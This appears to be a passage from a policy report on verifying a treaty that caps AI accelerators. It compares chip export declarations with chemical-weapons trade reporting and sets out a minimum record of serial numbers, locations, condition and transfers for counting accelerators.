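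Two governments' declarations can differ even when both report honestly. A cargo may leave one country in December and arrive in another in January. If it passes through a third country, the importer may name that country as the source. One government may weigh a whole mixture, while the other counts only the listed chemical in it. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove diversion.

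Accelerators would raise many of the same problems as chemicals. Suppose Taiwan declares that it sent 120,000 accelerators to Malaysia in a year, and Malaysia declares that it received 112,000. If 5,000 were still in transit on 31 December and Malaysia had recorded another 2,000 as coming from Singapore, 1,000 would remain unexplained. Officials could use serial numbers to identify those 1,000 and ask the seller about them, which they can't do with chemicals because they have only weights and dates to compare.

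Small errors matter more in an inventory, however, because they carry forward from year to year, whereas the convention's trade declarations each cover a single year. If 1,000 accelerators went missing each year and nobody resolved the difference, the count would be wrong by 5,000 after five years. Matching figures would also prove little if both governments had copied them from the same false invoice.

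The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful model for confidentiality. Companies report their trade to their own government, which adds up the figures before sending them to the OPCW. Routine reports under a treaty on accelerators could work the same way. Governments would keep the serial numbers, and the treaty body could ask for a random selection of them. This would protect customers' names, but it would also let each government edit the figures, so the treaty body would need to compare them with the list from the other country in each trade.

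### A minimum record

The record below would be enough for a treaty that limits how many accelerators a country has and where they are. "Partly" means that some companies keep the information, but it is often out of date or split between companies.

| Field | Purpose | Do companies already keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the accelerator or its board | Prevents double counting | Yes: the designer and usually the server maker |
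| Number of accelerators under that serial number | Converts boards, servers and racks to one unit | Yes, although an invoice may omit it |
| Exact model | Allows conversion to computing power | Yes: the designer and server maker |
| Number of the server or rack it is in | Lets inspectors find it | Partly: the build record is wrong after an unrecorded repair |
| Owner and operator | Identifies who must produce it | Partly: sellers know the first buyer, and data centres know their own customers |
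| Site address | Assigns it to a country | Partly: sellers have the delivery address, and the operator knows the present one |
| Condition: in transit, stored, in use, under repair or destroyed | Shows whether to count it | Partly: asset registers and repair files |
| Last transfer, confirmed by both sides | Shows who had it before | Partly: each side has its own papers, but seldom a joint record |
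| Date and method of last confirmation | Shows how far to trust the entry | Rarely: mainly for machines enrolled in monitoring software |
| Proof of destruction | Removes it from the count | Rarely: some owners have a recycler's certificate |

Designers and server makers could supply the first three fields for most existing accelerators within weeks if the law required it. Owners and operators would have to supply most of the rest. Adding the date and method of the last confirmation would improve current practice the most. "Johor, attested by an inspector in June" is much better evidence than "Johor, from the shipping label in 2024", but a database with only an address field would show both as "Johor".

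The list omits prices and tenants' names because they aren't needed for the count and companies would resist disclosing them. The draft treaty would also require a record of how the accelerators are connected, since it regulates clusters. A treaty that restricted who could use the accelerators, or for what, would require tenants' names. Those would have to come from the cloud companies, because no designer or server maker routinely has them.
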